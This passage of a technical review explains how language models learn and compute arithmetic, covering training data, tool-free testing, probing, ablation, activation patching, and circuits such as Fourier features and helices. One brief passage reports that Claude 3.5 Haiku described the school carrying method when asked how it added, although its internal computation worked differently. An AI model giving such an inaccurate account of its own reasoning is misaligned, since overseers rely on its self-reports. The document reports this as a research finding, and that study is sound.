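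Ordinary text was therefore not enough for the 1-billion-parameter model to learn reliable addition. Larger models learned more from it. Before the final phase, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of the full GSM8K test and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 56.2%, compared with 3.3% for the smallest. Solving that many word problems requires some arithmetic. However, the main phase did include a little mathematical text, such as scientific papers and web pages chosen for their mathematics.

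This history matters when researchers use OLMo 2 to study what models learn naturally. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter base model got 99% of simple additions right, and presented its mechanisms as products of standard pretraining. As the paper says, nobody had fine-tuned this model specifically on arithmetic, but the released base model had been through the final phase of pretraining, which included millions of tokens of sums.

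### What ordinary text teaches about numbers

A model trained on ordinary text learns something about numbers even if it can't add. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token. Because these tokens contain no information about a number's digits, the model has to learn from the text that 47 and 387 end in the same digit.

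To see whether it had, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to work out a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. They scored the probe with a formula that corrects for guessing, where *T* is the divisor:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

κ is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The best transformer reached 0.854 for *T* = 10, so the probe found the last digit about 87% of the time. The score rose smoothly throughout training.

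Fu and colleagues then removed different kinds of information from the training and repeated the test. The accuracies in this table follow from their κ scores.

| Training condition | Last digits found |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87% |
| Model can connect at most eight numbers at a time | 79% |
| Model never sees two numbers together | about 50% |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 36% |
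| Every number replaced at random | about 10%, no better than guessing |

The model evidently learned about a number from both the words around it and nearby numbers. Some methods try to trace a model's answer to individual training documents. These experiments instead trace a learned representation to a kind of information in the text, which is less specific but allows a direct test of cause and effect.

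The representation also seems to help with arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on sums of six and nine digits, the one that had first been trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers.

Repeating patterns in number embeddings are a less reliable sign of number knowledge. In many language models, these embeddings contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which researchers have taken as evidence of learned arithmetic structure. But Fu and colleagues found the same patterns in the model trained on random numbers, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the text. A model can also calculate well without the usual wave-like pattern. According to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, the embeddings of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model lack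 it, although the model does well at arithmetic.

### Training on sums alone

A network trained only on arithmetic problems can learn arithmetic only from that training, and it often needs very little data. Maltoni and Ferrara used 12,288 training examples for each operation. On one graphics card, their model learned binary addition in eight minutes and multiplication in 46. By the end of training, its average error on new addition problems was 0. Accuracy on new problems rose together with accuracy on the training problems, so the model did not go through an early period of only memorising its examples.

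Training doesn't always teach a model arithmetic, though. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition alone, using two random starting points for each of two optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into weight adjustments. On sums of up to nine digits, every run reached nearly perfect accuracy and produced similar embeddings. On sums small enough for each number to be a single token, the results varied. With the optimizer AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve new problems partway through training, but the other never did, although both had the same design and set of examples.

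The explanation that Fu and colleagues give is that splitting numbers into tokens makes the task more regular. In a nine-digit sum, each token of the answer holds three digits and follows the same rule:

answer token = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1000

"Mod 1000" means that only the last three digits remain. The same small problem occurs at every position, which pushes the network toward a representation that works for all of them. When each number is a single token, nothing in the examples forces the network to treat 412 as 4, 1 and 2. Two starting points per optimizer are too few to estimate how often such a run fails.

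The learned structure also depends on the base used to write numbers in the training data. Training on decimal addition produced embeddings from which remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were easy to read. Training on base-15 addition did the same for 3, 5 and 15. The designers hadn't specified either set of divisors, so the network must have learned them from the examples.

### Adding and withholding examples

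Changing the training data and training again is the clearest way to test whether the data causes a skill. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did this with the smallest OLMo 2 model, replacing 0.09% of its training text with synthetic word problems in arithmetic modulo 23, where counting starts again at 0 after 22. The resulting model did much better on such problems than the ordinary version. It could also solve problems that needed more than ten steps, although its training solutions had at most ten. The added problems therefore produced the skill, but models trained only on them were more accurate.

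There may be a minimum share of examples below which adding more has no effect. Chan and colleagues trained small models on 1.1 billion tokens and varied the share of examples of a comparison task. With 0.01% or less, the models never learned to compare and instead favoured an answer because of its position in the question. With 0.1%, they began to use the correct method after about 2,500 training steps, and with 1%, within the first 1,000. The thresholds for addition may differ, but the result shows how a developer could create a skill by increasing a very small part of the data.

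The content of the training examples affects how much of the method a network must learn on its own. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) used Pythia-1B, an open model trained on general text, which at first got 0% of four-number addition problems right. The paper's fine-tuning examples were finished sums that gave only the answers, so the model had to learn a method the examples didn't show. It learned the leftmost digits first, the reverse of the order in which people add columns.

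In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) also supplied the method. They wrote out calculations step by step in Indonesian, using a left-to-right school method called GASING, and trained an 86-million-parameter model on them. The model solved more than 80% of the problems they had kept out of training. It first learned to follow the steps and later could produce intermediate results without working through them. By the working criterion, this is still learned arithmetic, even though people chose the procedure.

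Withholding examples from training can show how far a learned skill extends. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested whether models could handle the digit 0 in arithmetic without having seen it in training. Two of the models, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, had already seen 0 in their earlier training on general text, so the researchers gave them new tokens for every digit and sign. With the new tokens, the two models did no better on 0 than smaller models did. What they had learned about arithmetic earlier was apparently tied to the usual symbols.

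Developers keep adding mathematical examples. For its next family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 generated 100 new problems from each problem in MATH, an existing collection, and again had a language model rewrite the solutions as discussions. In a trial, training on 0.9 billion tokens of these discussions, mixed with an equal amount of general text, raised the score on GSM8K by 14.8 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.75 points. Ai2 publishes its training recipes, so anyone can see that deliberate training is partly responsible for its models' arithmetic. When a developer keeps its recipe secret, an outsider can't tell from good arithmetic alone whether the model learned from targeted examples or from sums that happened to be in its training text.

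## How can an open-weight model be tested for arithmetic of its own?

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an outsider can find out where its arithmetic happens, even when the training data is secret. The tester first stops the model from using tools or writing out its working, then sets problems that it can't have memorised. If the answers are still right, the model is calculating inside its forward passes, and further tests can show which parts of the network are responsible.

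### Taking away tools and written working

Anyone with a computer large enough to run the model can follow this procedure:

1. Download the weights, note the exact version and disconnect the computer from the network. This rules out a calculator on someone else's server.
2. Run the model with generic code that only runs the network, appends the highest-scoring token and repeats. This rules out a calculator on the same computer, because nothing in the code can carry out a tool call. It also rules out fixed arithmetic code like Dietz and Klakow's module, which generic code wouldn't run.
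3. Save every token that the model produces, including any that a chat program would hide. This exposes hidden written reasoning.
4. End the prompt where the answer should begin, and allow only as many tokens as the answer needs. This leaves no room for written working.

Greedy decoding, which means always taking the highest-scoring token, also makes the test easier to repeat. Bolton, Tilaye and Day used it on five small open-weight models in *Close enough?* (2026). Their prompts contained only two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens.

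The third step matters because a short reply can follow a lot of hidden work. In a test in July 2026, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, answered 347 × 147 in one line but produced 136 tokens. On 1234 × 567, it reached a 256-token limit and returned no answer. Without a full record, a tester might count the first result as internal arithmetic and the second as a failure to multiply.

Even with all four precautions, a model that needs several tokens for its answer can read the digits it has already written, so a test of a single forward pass needs answers that fit in one token. Llama 3 has a token for every whole number up to 999, so a problem like 652 + 185 would work. The Qwen models write one digit per token, so the test would be limited to problems with answers from 0 to 9.

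The procedure doesn't rule out hand-coded weights.

Taking away a calculator can also make a model look worse at arithmetic than it is. For a Stanford course project, two students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open-weight model, to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One version, which had a calculator throughout its reinforcement learning, solved 54.3% of the problems with the calculator but only 3.6% without it. A version that never had the calculator during reinforcement learning solved 36.8% without it.

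The first version may not have lost its ability to do arithmetic. With the calculator switched off, about two-thirds of its replies still contained calls to it, and one contained 135 before running out of tokens. When the students instead withdrew the calculator gradually during training, the model scored 0.368 without it. Another version, which had rarely called the calculator, scored about as well without it (0.579) as with it (0.599).

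The project used only 50 test problems and one training run per version. Countdown also requires searching for the right combination, and the models could write out their reasoning, so the scores don't measure internal arithmetic alone. Still, a tester who gets a low score should check the saved tokens for attempted tool calls before concluding that the model can't calculate.

### Ruling out recall

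A model without tools could still have memorised the answers. The best protection is to use problems from a set so large that almost none of them could have appeared in the training text.

There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which gives (9 × 10^7)² = 8.1 × 10^15 ordered pairs. The main training phase of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used about 4 × 10^12 tokens. If each token holds up to three digits, a written sum takes 11 tokens: three for each of the two numbers, three for the answer, and one each for the plus and equals signs. Even if the whole training text were a list of different eight-digit sums, it would contain about 3.6 × 10^11 of them, or one pair in 22,000.

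A model that had learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* could answer twice as many pairs from memory, or one in 11,000. A test of 1,000 random pairs would include, on average, about 0.09 pairs that it could answer this way. With ten times as much training text, the average would still be less than one.

Correct answers to short problems don't rule out memorization. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 810,000 of three-digit numbers, so a large training text could contain most of them.

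Long random problems rule out recall of whole answers, but a model could still recall parts of them. With three-digit tokens, a long sum breaks into pieces such as 748 + 291, and there are only a million possible pieces. A model could recall the answer to each piece, then line up the results and carry. This is still calculation, since people do much the same with single digits, but it relies on a much larger memorised table. In multiplication, a model could get the last digit from the last digits of the two numbers and guess the first digits from their rough size, so testers should count an answer as correct only if every digit is right.

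The wrong answers are also informative. Bie and colleagues looked at long additions for columns that add up to 9 or 10, where being off by one changes whether there is a carry. They assumed that a model makes an error at each such column with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets all *n* of them right with this probability:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 15, the formula gives about 74%. On problems with exactly 15 such columns, it predicted particularly well where Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would make its first carrying error. Such errors are hard to explain if the model is reproducing memorised sums.

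Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in multiplication. When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random guessing. A preference for even digits can't explain this, because only about half of the correct tens digits were even. The model seems to have computed whether the digit was odd or even without computing the digit itself. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which got far fewer problems right.

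More problems make the accuracy score more precise. A score *p* from *n* problems has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 problems per length and operation, this is at most 1.6 percentage points. With 100 per length, the number Bie and colleagues used, it can reach 5 points. A tester should also add some sums with long runs of carries, which random pairs rarely contain. Each test should use newly generated problems, in case a model has been trained on the old ones.

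Grading rules can also change the result. Bie and colleagues accepted a reply if any number in it was correct, even if the model then gave a different final answer. That is reasonable for a study of how models fail, but a test of whether a model can calculate should accept only one answer per reply.

### Accuracy without tools

Recent results for open-weight models depend heavily on the operation and the length of the numbers. The addition figures below come from Li and Subramani, the subtraction figure from *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) and the multiplication figures from Bolton and colleagues.

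| Problem | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% |
| Two-digit addition | Qwen3-4B | 98% |
| Two-digit addition | Gemma 2 2B | 80% |
| One-digit subtraction | Qwen3-8B | about 57% |
| Multiplication, at most two digits by two | Qwen3.5-2B | 66.6% |
| Multiplication, three digits by three | Qwen3.5-2B | 26.5% |
| Multiplication, two digits by two | Gemma 4 E2B | 40% |
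| Multiplication, two digits by three | Gemma 4 E2B | 18% |
| Multiplication, three digits by three | Gemma 4 E2B | 2.6% |
| Multiplication, three digits by four | Gemma 4 E2B | 0.8% |

These are all small models, so the figures probably understate what the best open-weight models can do. Even among small models, though, the larger one isn't always more accurate. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 60.8% across all the multiplication problems, while the larger Qwen3.5-2B scored 56.4%. Bie and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on longer additions, with numbers of up to 100 digits, and its accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer.

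The subtraction result looks strange for a model that got almost every addition right. Half of the subtractions had negative answers, so a model that got only the positive ones right would score about 50%. The prompt may also matter. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* gave no solved examples in these tests, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B did poorly on both addition and subtraction. In *Modular Arithmetic*, models with the same names scored at least 98.5% on both. If the two papers used the same weights, the difference must come from the problems, the prompts or the grading. A low score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't calculate.

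There is little evidence about division beyond the poor scores that Kreitner and colleagues found for models using little or no written reasoning.

### Probing

Accuracy on long random problems can show that a model calculates, but not how. To find out which parts of the model are involved, researchers use three kinds of internal test: probing, ablation and activation patching.

Probes, which Fu and colleagues used to read last digits from number embeddings, also work on the values in later layers. Researchers might look for carrying by saving the values at one layer for thousands of sums and training a probe to tell whether the units column produces a carry. If the probe also works on new sums, the values at that layer contain information about the carry. *Addition in Four Movements* used such probes to read the carry from each column of three-digit sums and each digit of the result.

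A probe can fail to find information that a model contains, because the result can depend on the type of probe. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained several types to predict the first digit of a model's answer to three-digit additions, whether or not the answer was right. A linear probe failed at every layer, but a circular probe, which treats the digits as points on a circle, did much better, as did two other types.

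A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. First, the probe may do the calculation itself. The model's internal values include information about 36 and 59 as soon as it has read them, so a powerful enough probe could learn to add the two numbers. Second, the network may compute something that later layers ignore.

Early decoding is a related method that doesn't require training a probe. It takes the values at an earlier layer and applies the network's last step, which turns internal values into a prediction. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) used it on GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open-weight model with 44 layers. For additions with larger numbers, the correct answer began to appear around layers 35 to 40 and became much more likely in the last layer. Like a probe, early decoding only reads information, so it also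 has the second problem.

### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a model needs a part of its network. Researchers switch the part off, run the model again and measure how much less accurate its answers become. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero. However, zero may be a very unusual output for that part, so it could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Mean ablation instead uses the part's average output over a set of other prompts.

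In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) applied mean ablation to two Llama 2 models from 2023. They took sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and replaced "plus" with "nothing", which kept the form of the sentence but removed the sum. They then replaced the output of each selected part of the model with that part's average output over the altered sentences.

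Zhang and colleagues switched off the parts of the models that mattered most, which were certain feedforward blocks and fewer than 5% of the attention heads (the separate attention units within each layer). Accuracy dropped by around 70%.

A large drop doesn't show that a part is specifically for arithmetic, because removing a part that every task needs would also ruin the sums. Li and Subramani therefore compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of parts of the same number and kinds:

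necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 100% but falls to 90% without the random set and 20% without the chosen set, the necessity is 0.7. Comparing against the random set corrects for the general harm of making the network smaller. To find out whether the chosen parts are specific to addition, researchers must also test the damaged model on other tasks.

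### Activation patching

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Take two prompts, 36 + 59 = and 31 + 59 =, with the answers 95 and 90. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, although both are ordinary sums. The test has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the network's internal values.
2. Run the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one part, at one token, with its saved value from the clean run.
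4. Measure how far the prediction has moved from 90 towards 95.

A logit is the raw score that a network gives to a possible next token. The measure for all three runs is:

score = logit(95) − logit(90)

The score should be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one. The share of the difference that the patch recovers is:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

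If the score is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the recovered share is (3 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.7. The share is 0 if the patch made no difference and 1 if it fully restored the clean score.

The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Both sums carry a 1 from the units column, since 6 + 9 = 15 and 1 + 9 = 10, and both answers have a 9 in the tens column. The test can therefore locate parts of the model that help to determine the units digit, but not parts that determine whether there is a carry. Comparing 36 + 59 with 30 + 59 = 89, which has no carry, could find those. If a model writes one digit per token, 95 and 90 begin with the same token, so the researcher has to include the 9 in the prompt and compare the scores for 5 and 0.

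The position of the patch also matters. Replacing the values at the token for 31 in the first layer would recover almost everything, but only because it changes the question to 36 + 59. Patches at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, are more informative. If the recovered share there rises at a certain layer, information about the changed number probably reaches the last token at that layer.

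Patching avoids the main objection to probes, which is that the trained classifier could do the addition itself. It needs no classifier because it changes the model's own calculation. If copying one value moves the prediction from 90 to 95, later parts of the network must have used something in that value.

Baeumel and colleagues used early decoding on GPT-NeoX-20B and found a clear plus sign at layer 37. They then ran 78 + 62 while copying in attention outputs from 78 − 62. Doing this at layer 14 cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%, so the model was already using information about the operation long before the plus sign became readable. They also copied in values from 78 + 93 to see where the model used the second number. From these swaps, they concluded that attention in layers 12 to 19 passes on information from the question.

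A patch copies everything that differs between the two runs at that point, so it doesn't always show which piece of information mattered. A recovered share near 0 doesn't prove that a part is irrelevant, because another part may supply the same information. Patching may also put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*, by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), is an early example of this kind of study. Causal mediation analysis treats parts of the network as steps between the question and the answer and changes them to measure their effect on the prediction. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study identified the attention layers that mattered most for arithmetic questions but did not explain or check their behaviour in depth. Later work cites it as evidence that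 the last feedforward blocks compute the answer.

### How specific are arithmetic circuits?

A proposed circuit is a set of important parts that researchers claim carry out the task together. For such a claim to be useful, roughly the same parts should matter across different sums, and they should matter more for sums than for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani tested both conditions on five open-weight models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included two-digit addition, logic problems and science exam questions.

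Patching every part separately would have taken too long, since the models had up to 350,208 neurons. Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate the effect of many patches at once. Both build on this approximation:

effect of patch ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the score for the correct answer changes as the part's value changes. The first method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The second, RelP, calculates the gradient with modified rules.

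For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They built one set of circuits from whole attention heads and feedforward blocks and another from individual neurons in those blocks. Each cell below gives the EAP-IG result, then the RelP result.

| Measure | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
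| Share of one example's selected parts that are in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but most of the neurons selected for one example weren't in the task's circuit.

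Addition was a partial exception. In a stricter comparison, Li and Subramani counted only heads and blocks that they had selected in every example, then removed those in one task's circuit but not in another's. Removing parts specific to a task other than addition harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Removing parts specific to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on sums and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. At least in these models, some large parts seem to matter much more for addition than for other tasks.

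The method affects which parts end up in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of ablation mattered less, and setting values to zero gave very similar results to using averages.

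The addition problems in this study were also short enough for a model to have memorised. A circuit for two-digit sums could recall answers, calculate them or do some of both, and removing it would lower accuracy in every case. To tell whether a circuit calculates, researchers would have to repeat the test on longer random sums that the model gets right.

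## What calculation do trained models carry out?

The clearest answers come from networks small enough to analyse almost completely, which researchers trained from random weights. Language models are harder to analyse, and researchers still disagree about how they answer even a simple sum such as 36 + 59.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. It quickly got those right but failed on the rest. It solved nearly all the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training problems.

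The weights showed that the network had turned addition into rotation. It works in four steps:

1. The embeddings place each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *w*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, which the network stores as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. The attention and feedforward parts combine the angles of the two numbers.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1 when *c* is right and less than 1 when it is wrong.
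4. The network adds up these scores over all its circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The second step relies on a standard identity from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network can therefore find the angle of the sum by multiplying sines and cosines.

This network used five circles, with *w* = 2π*k*/113 for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In theory one circle is enough, but on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is 112/113 of a full turn. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so its total is far below the right answer's when the network adds the scores from all five circles.

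The evidence for this mechanism is unusually strong. A sum of the cosines in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced the network's error by 70%.

Other networks learn variations on this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work showing that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms for the same task. Simple networks without attention also used many more frequencies than one-layer transformers did. Circles still appear in quite different designs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same use of trigonometry in a diffusion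 model (the kind of network behind many image generators) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Adding by columns

Small transformers trained on ordinary sums written digit by digit learn something closer to the school method. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a network that adds five-digit numbers. For each column, it adds the two digits and checks whether the column to the right produces a carry. In some cases it also checks the column beyond that. It works out each digit of the answer one step before writing it. Switching off the attention heads at a single step mainly caused errors in one digit of the answer, as this explanation predicts.

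The method fails when a carry has to pass through two or more columns. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), describes a fix that sorts columns into three kinds. A column with 6 + 7 always produces a carry, one with 2 + 3 never does, and one with 5 + 4 does only if it receives a carry from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the units column produces a carry and the other two columns each add up to 9, so the carry passes through both and the answer is 1003.

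Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the layers of small networks divide the calculation in a similar way. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the feedforward part then adds it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of this arrangement in three language models with about 7 billion parameters.

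A network can add column by column and also represent digits as points on a circle. Without the carry, adding a column of two decimal digits is addition modulo 10, which a network could do with angles or by memorising the answers for all 100 pairs of digits. Evidence that a network works column by column doesn't show which of these it does.

### Waves and helices in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for similar structure in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of new sums right. When they decoded the model's answer from its middle layers, it was often within 10 of the correct one, and later layers made it exact.

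At each layer, the model raises or lowers the score of every possible answer. Zhou and colleagues treated these scores as a curve over the numbers from 0 to 520 and used Fourier analysis to split the curve into waves. Long waves raise the scores of numbers of about the right size. Short waves, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers that have the right remainder when divided by the period. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raises the score of every even number. Adding the five strongest waves in the final scores is enough to single out 108.

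To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of its attention parts, its feedforward parts or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each change.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feedforward parts | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. With long waves filtered out of the feedforward parts, it often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. With short waves filtered out of the attention parts, it missed by less than 6. These filtering results are better evidence than wave patterns in the embeddings, which Fu and colleagues found even in a model trained on random numbers.

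Fine-tuning on sums may have changed how GPT-2-XL adds, so Zhou and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning. They found similar waves in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a Microsoft model. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, its answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these closed models use the same mechanism. But a model using the school method would also be off by 10 if it failed to carry from the units column, so the errors alone don't show which method a model uses.

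Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, these models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number *a* with nine values:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

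This representation has four circles and one line. It is called a generalized helix because a point that moves around a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix.

The last digit of 36 + 59 shows how such a representation could be used to add. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so a number ending in 6 sits at 216° and one ending in 9 sits at 324°. Together they make 540°. After removing a full turn, 180° remains, which is the angle for 5. The trigonometric identity gives the same result:

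cos 216° × cos 324° − sin 216° × sin 324° = (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1 = cos 180°

On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°. The two numbers sit at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the angle for 95. In principle this circle gives the whole answer, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95, so a small error could give the wrong answer. The circle with period 10 puts those neighbours ten times further apart.

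Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching between sums that differed in the first number. At the best layer, copying all the values raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 on average. Copying only what the nine-value helix captures raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The increase was 6.13 with a standard method for compressing data into nine values, and 3.09 with a polynomial.

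Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. Feedforward parts in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of the accuracy it had with the real inputs.

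"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" doesn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. It suggests that the model may use trigonometric identities, and notes that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate this calculation in the small network either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the answer also had less influence than in the other two. The evidence that these models store numbers on a helix is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add by rotating it.

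### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the same kind of calculation very differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations, with answers short enough to fit in one token. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely.

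One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. Each neuron makes the correct answer, 158, only slightly more likely, but together they make it the most likely answer.

Several rough rules can together pick out an exact answer. For 36 + 59, suppose one rule favours results from 90 to 99, another favours odd numbers and a third favours multiples of 5. Only 95 satisfies all three.

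Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit preserved 96% of the correct answer's relative score. In the middle and late layers, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough. They then compared each of these neurons with a list of rules they had drawn up, and 91% matched at least one rule.

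Next, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Some accuracy remained because each answer relies on several rules. When they instead switched off neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem, 25 per layer were enough to bring Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to 0.

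These experiments show that the selected neurons matter, but the rules may not describe everything the neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking at plots, and counted a neuron as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. They acknowledge that this approach may impose human categories on the model. They also studied only models that put several digits in one token, and say that models with one digit per token might work differently.

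### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model released in October 2024, which they could inspect because they work at Anthropic. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute made of 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret, for the model's feedforward parts. They traced how these features influence one another in the substitute, then changed the corresponding values in the real model to check the result.

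Lindsey and colleagues found two paths that a language model uses to calculate 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. It has features for adding something near 57 and for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and these lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. They compare this step to looking up the answer in a table.

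When the paths meet, the model only needs the rough estimate to choose between numbers that end in 5. The nearest to 92 is 95, so the model can get the tens digit right without an explicit carry. When asked how it got the answer, however, it described the usual school method.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict when a measurement would end. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45. In academic citations, the feature is active when a journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ends in 9. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model adds 36 to 1959 and predicts 1995.

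That citation may well have been in the training data, so a correct year doesn't prove that the model calculated it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the lookup to get the last digit. This is strong evidence that one learned part of the model performs the same calculation in different kinds of text.

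The model can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but other features indicate that there is more to calculate, and the model answers 27.

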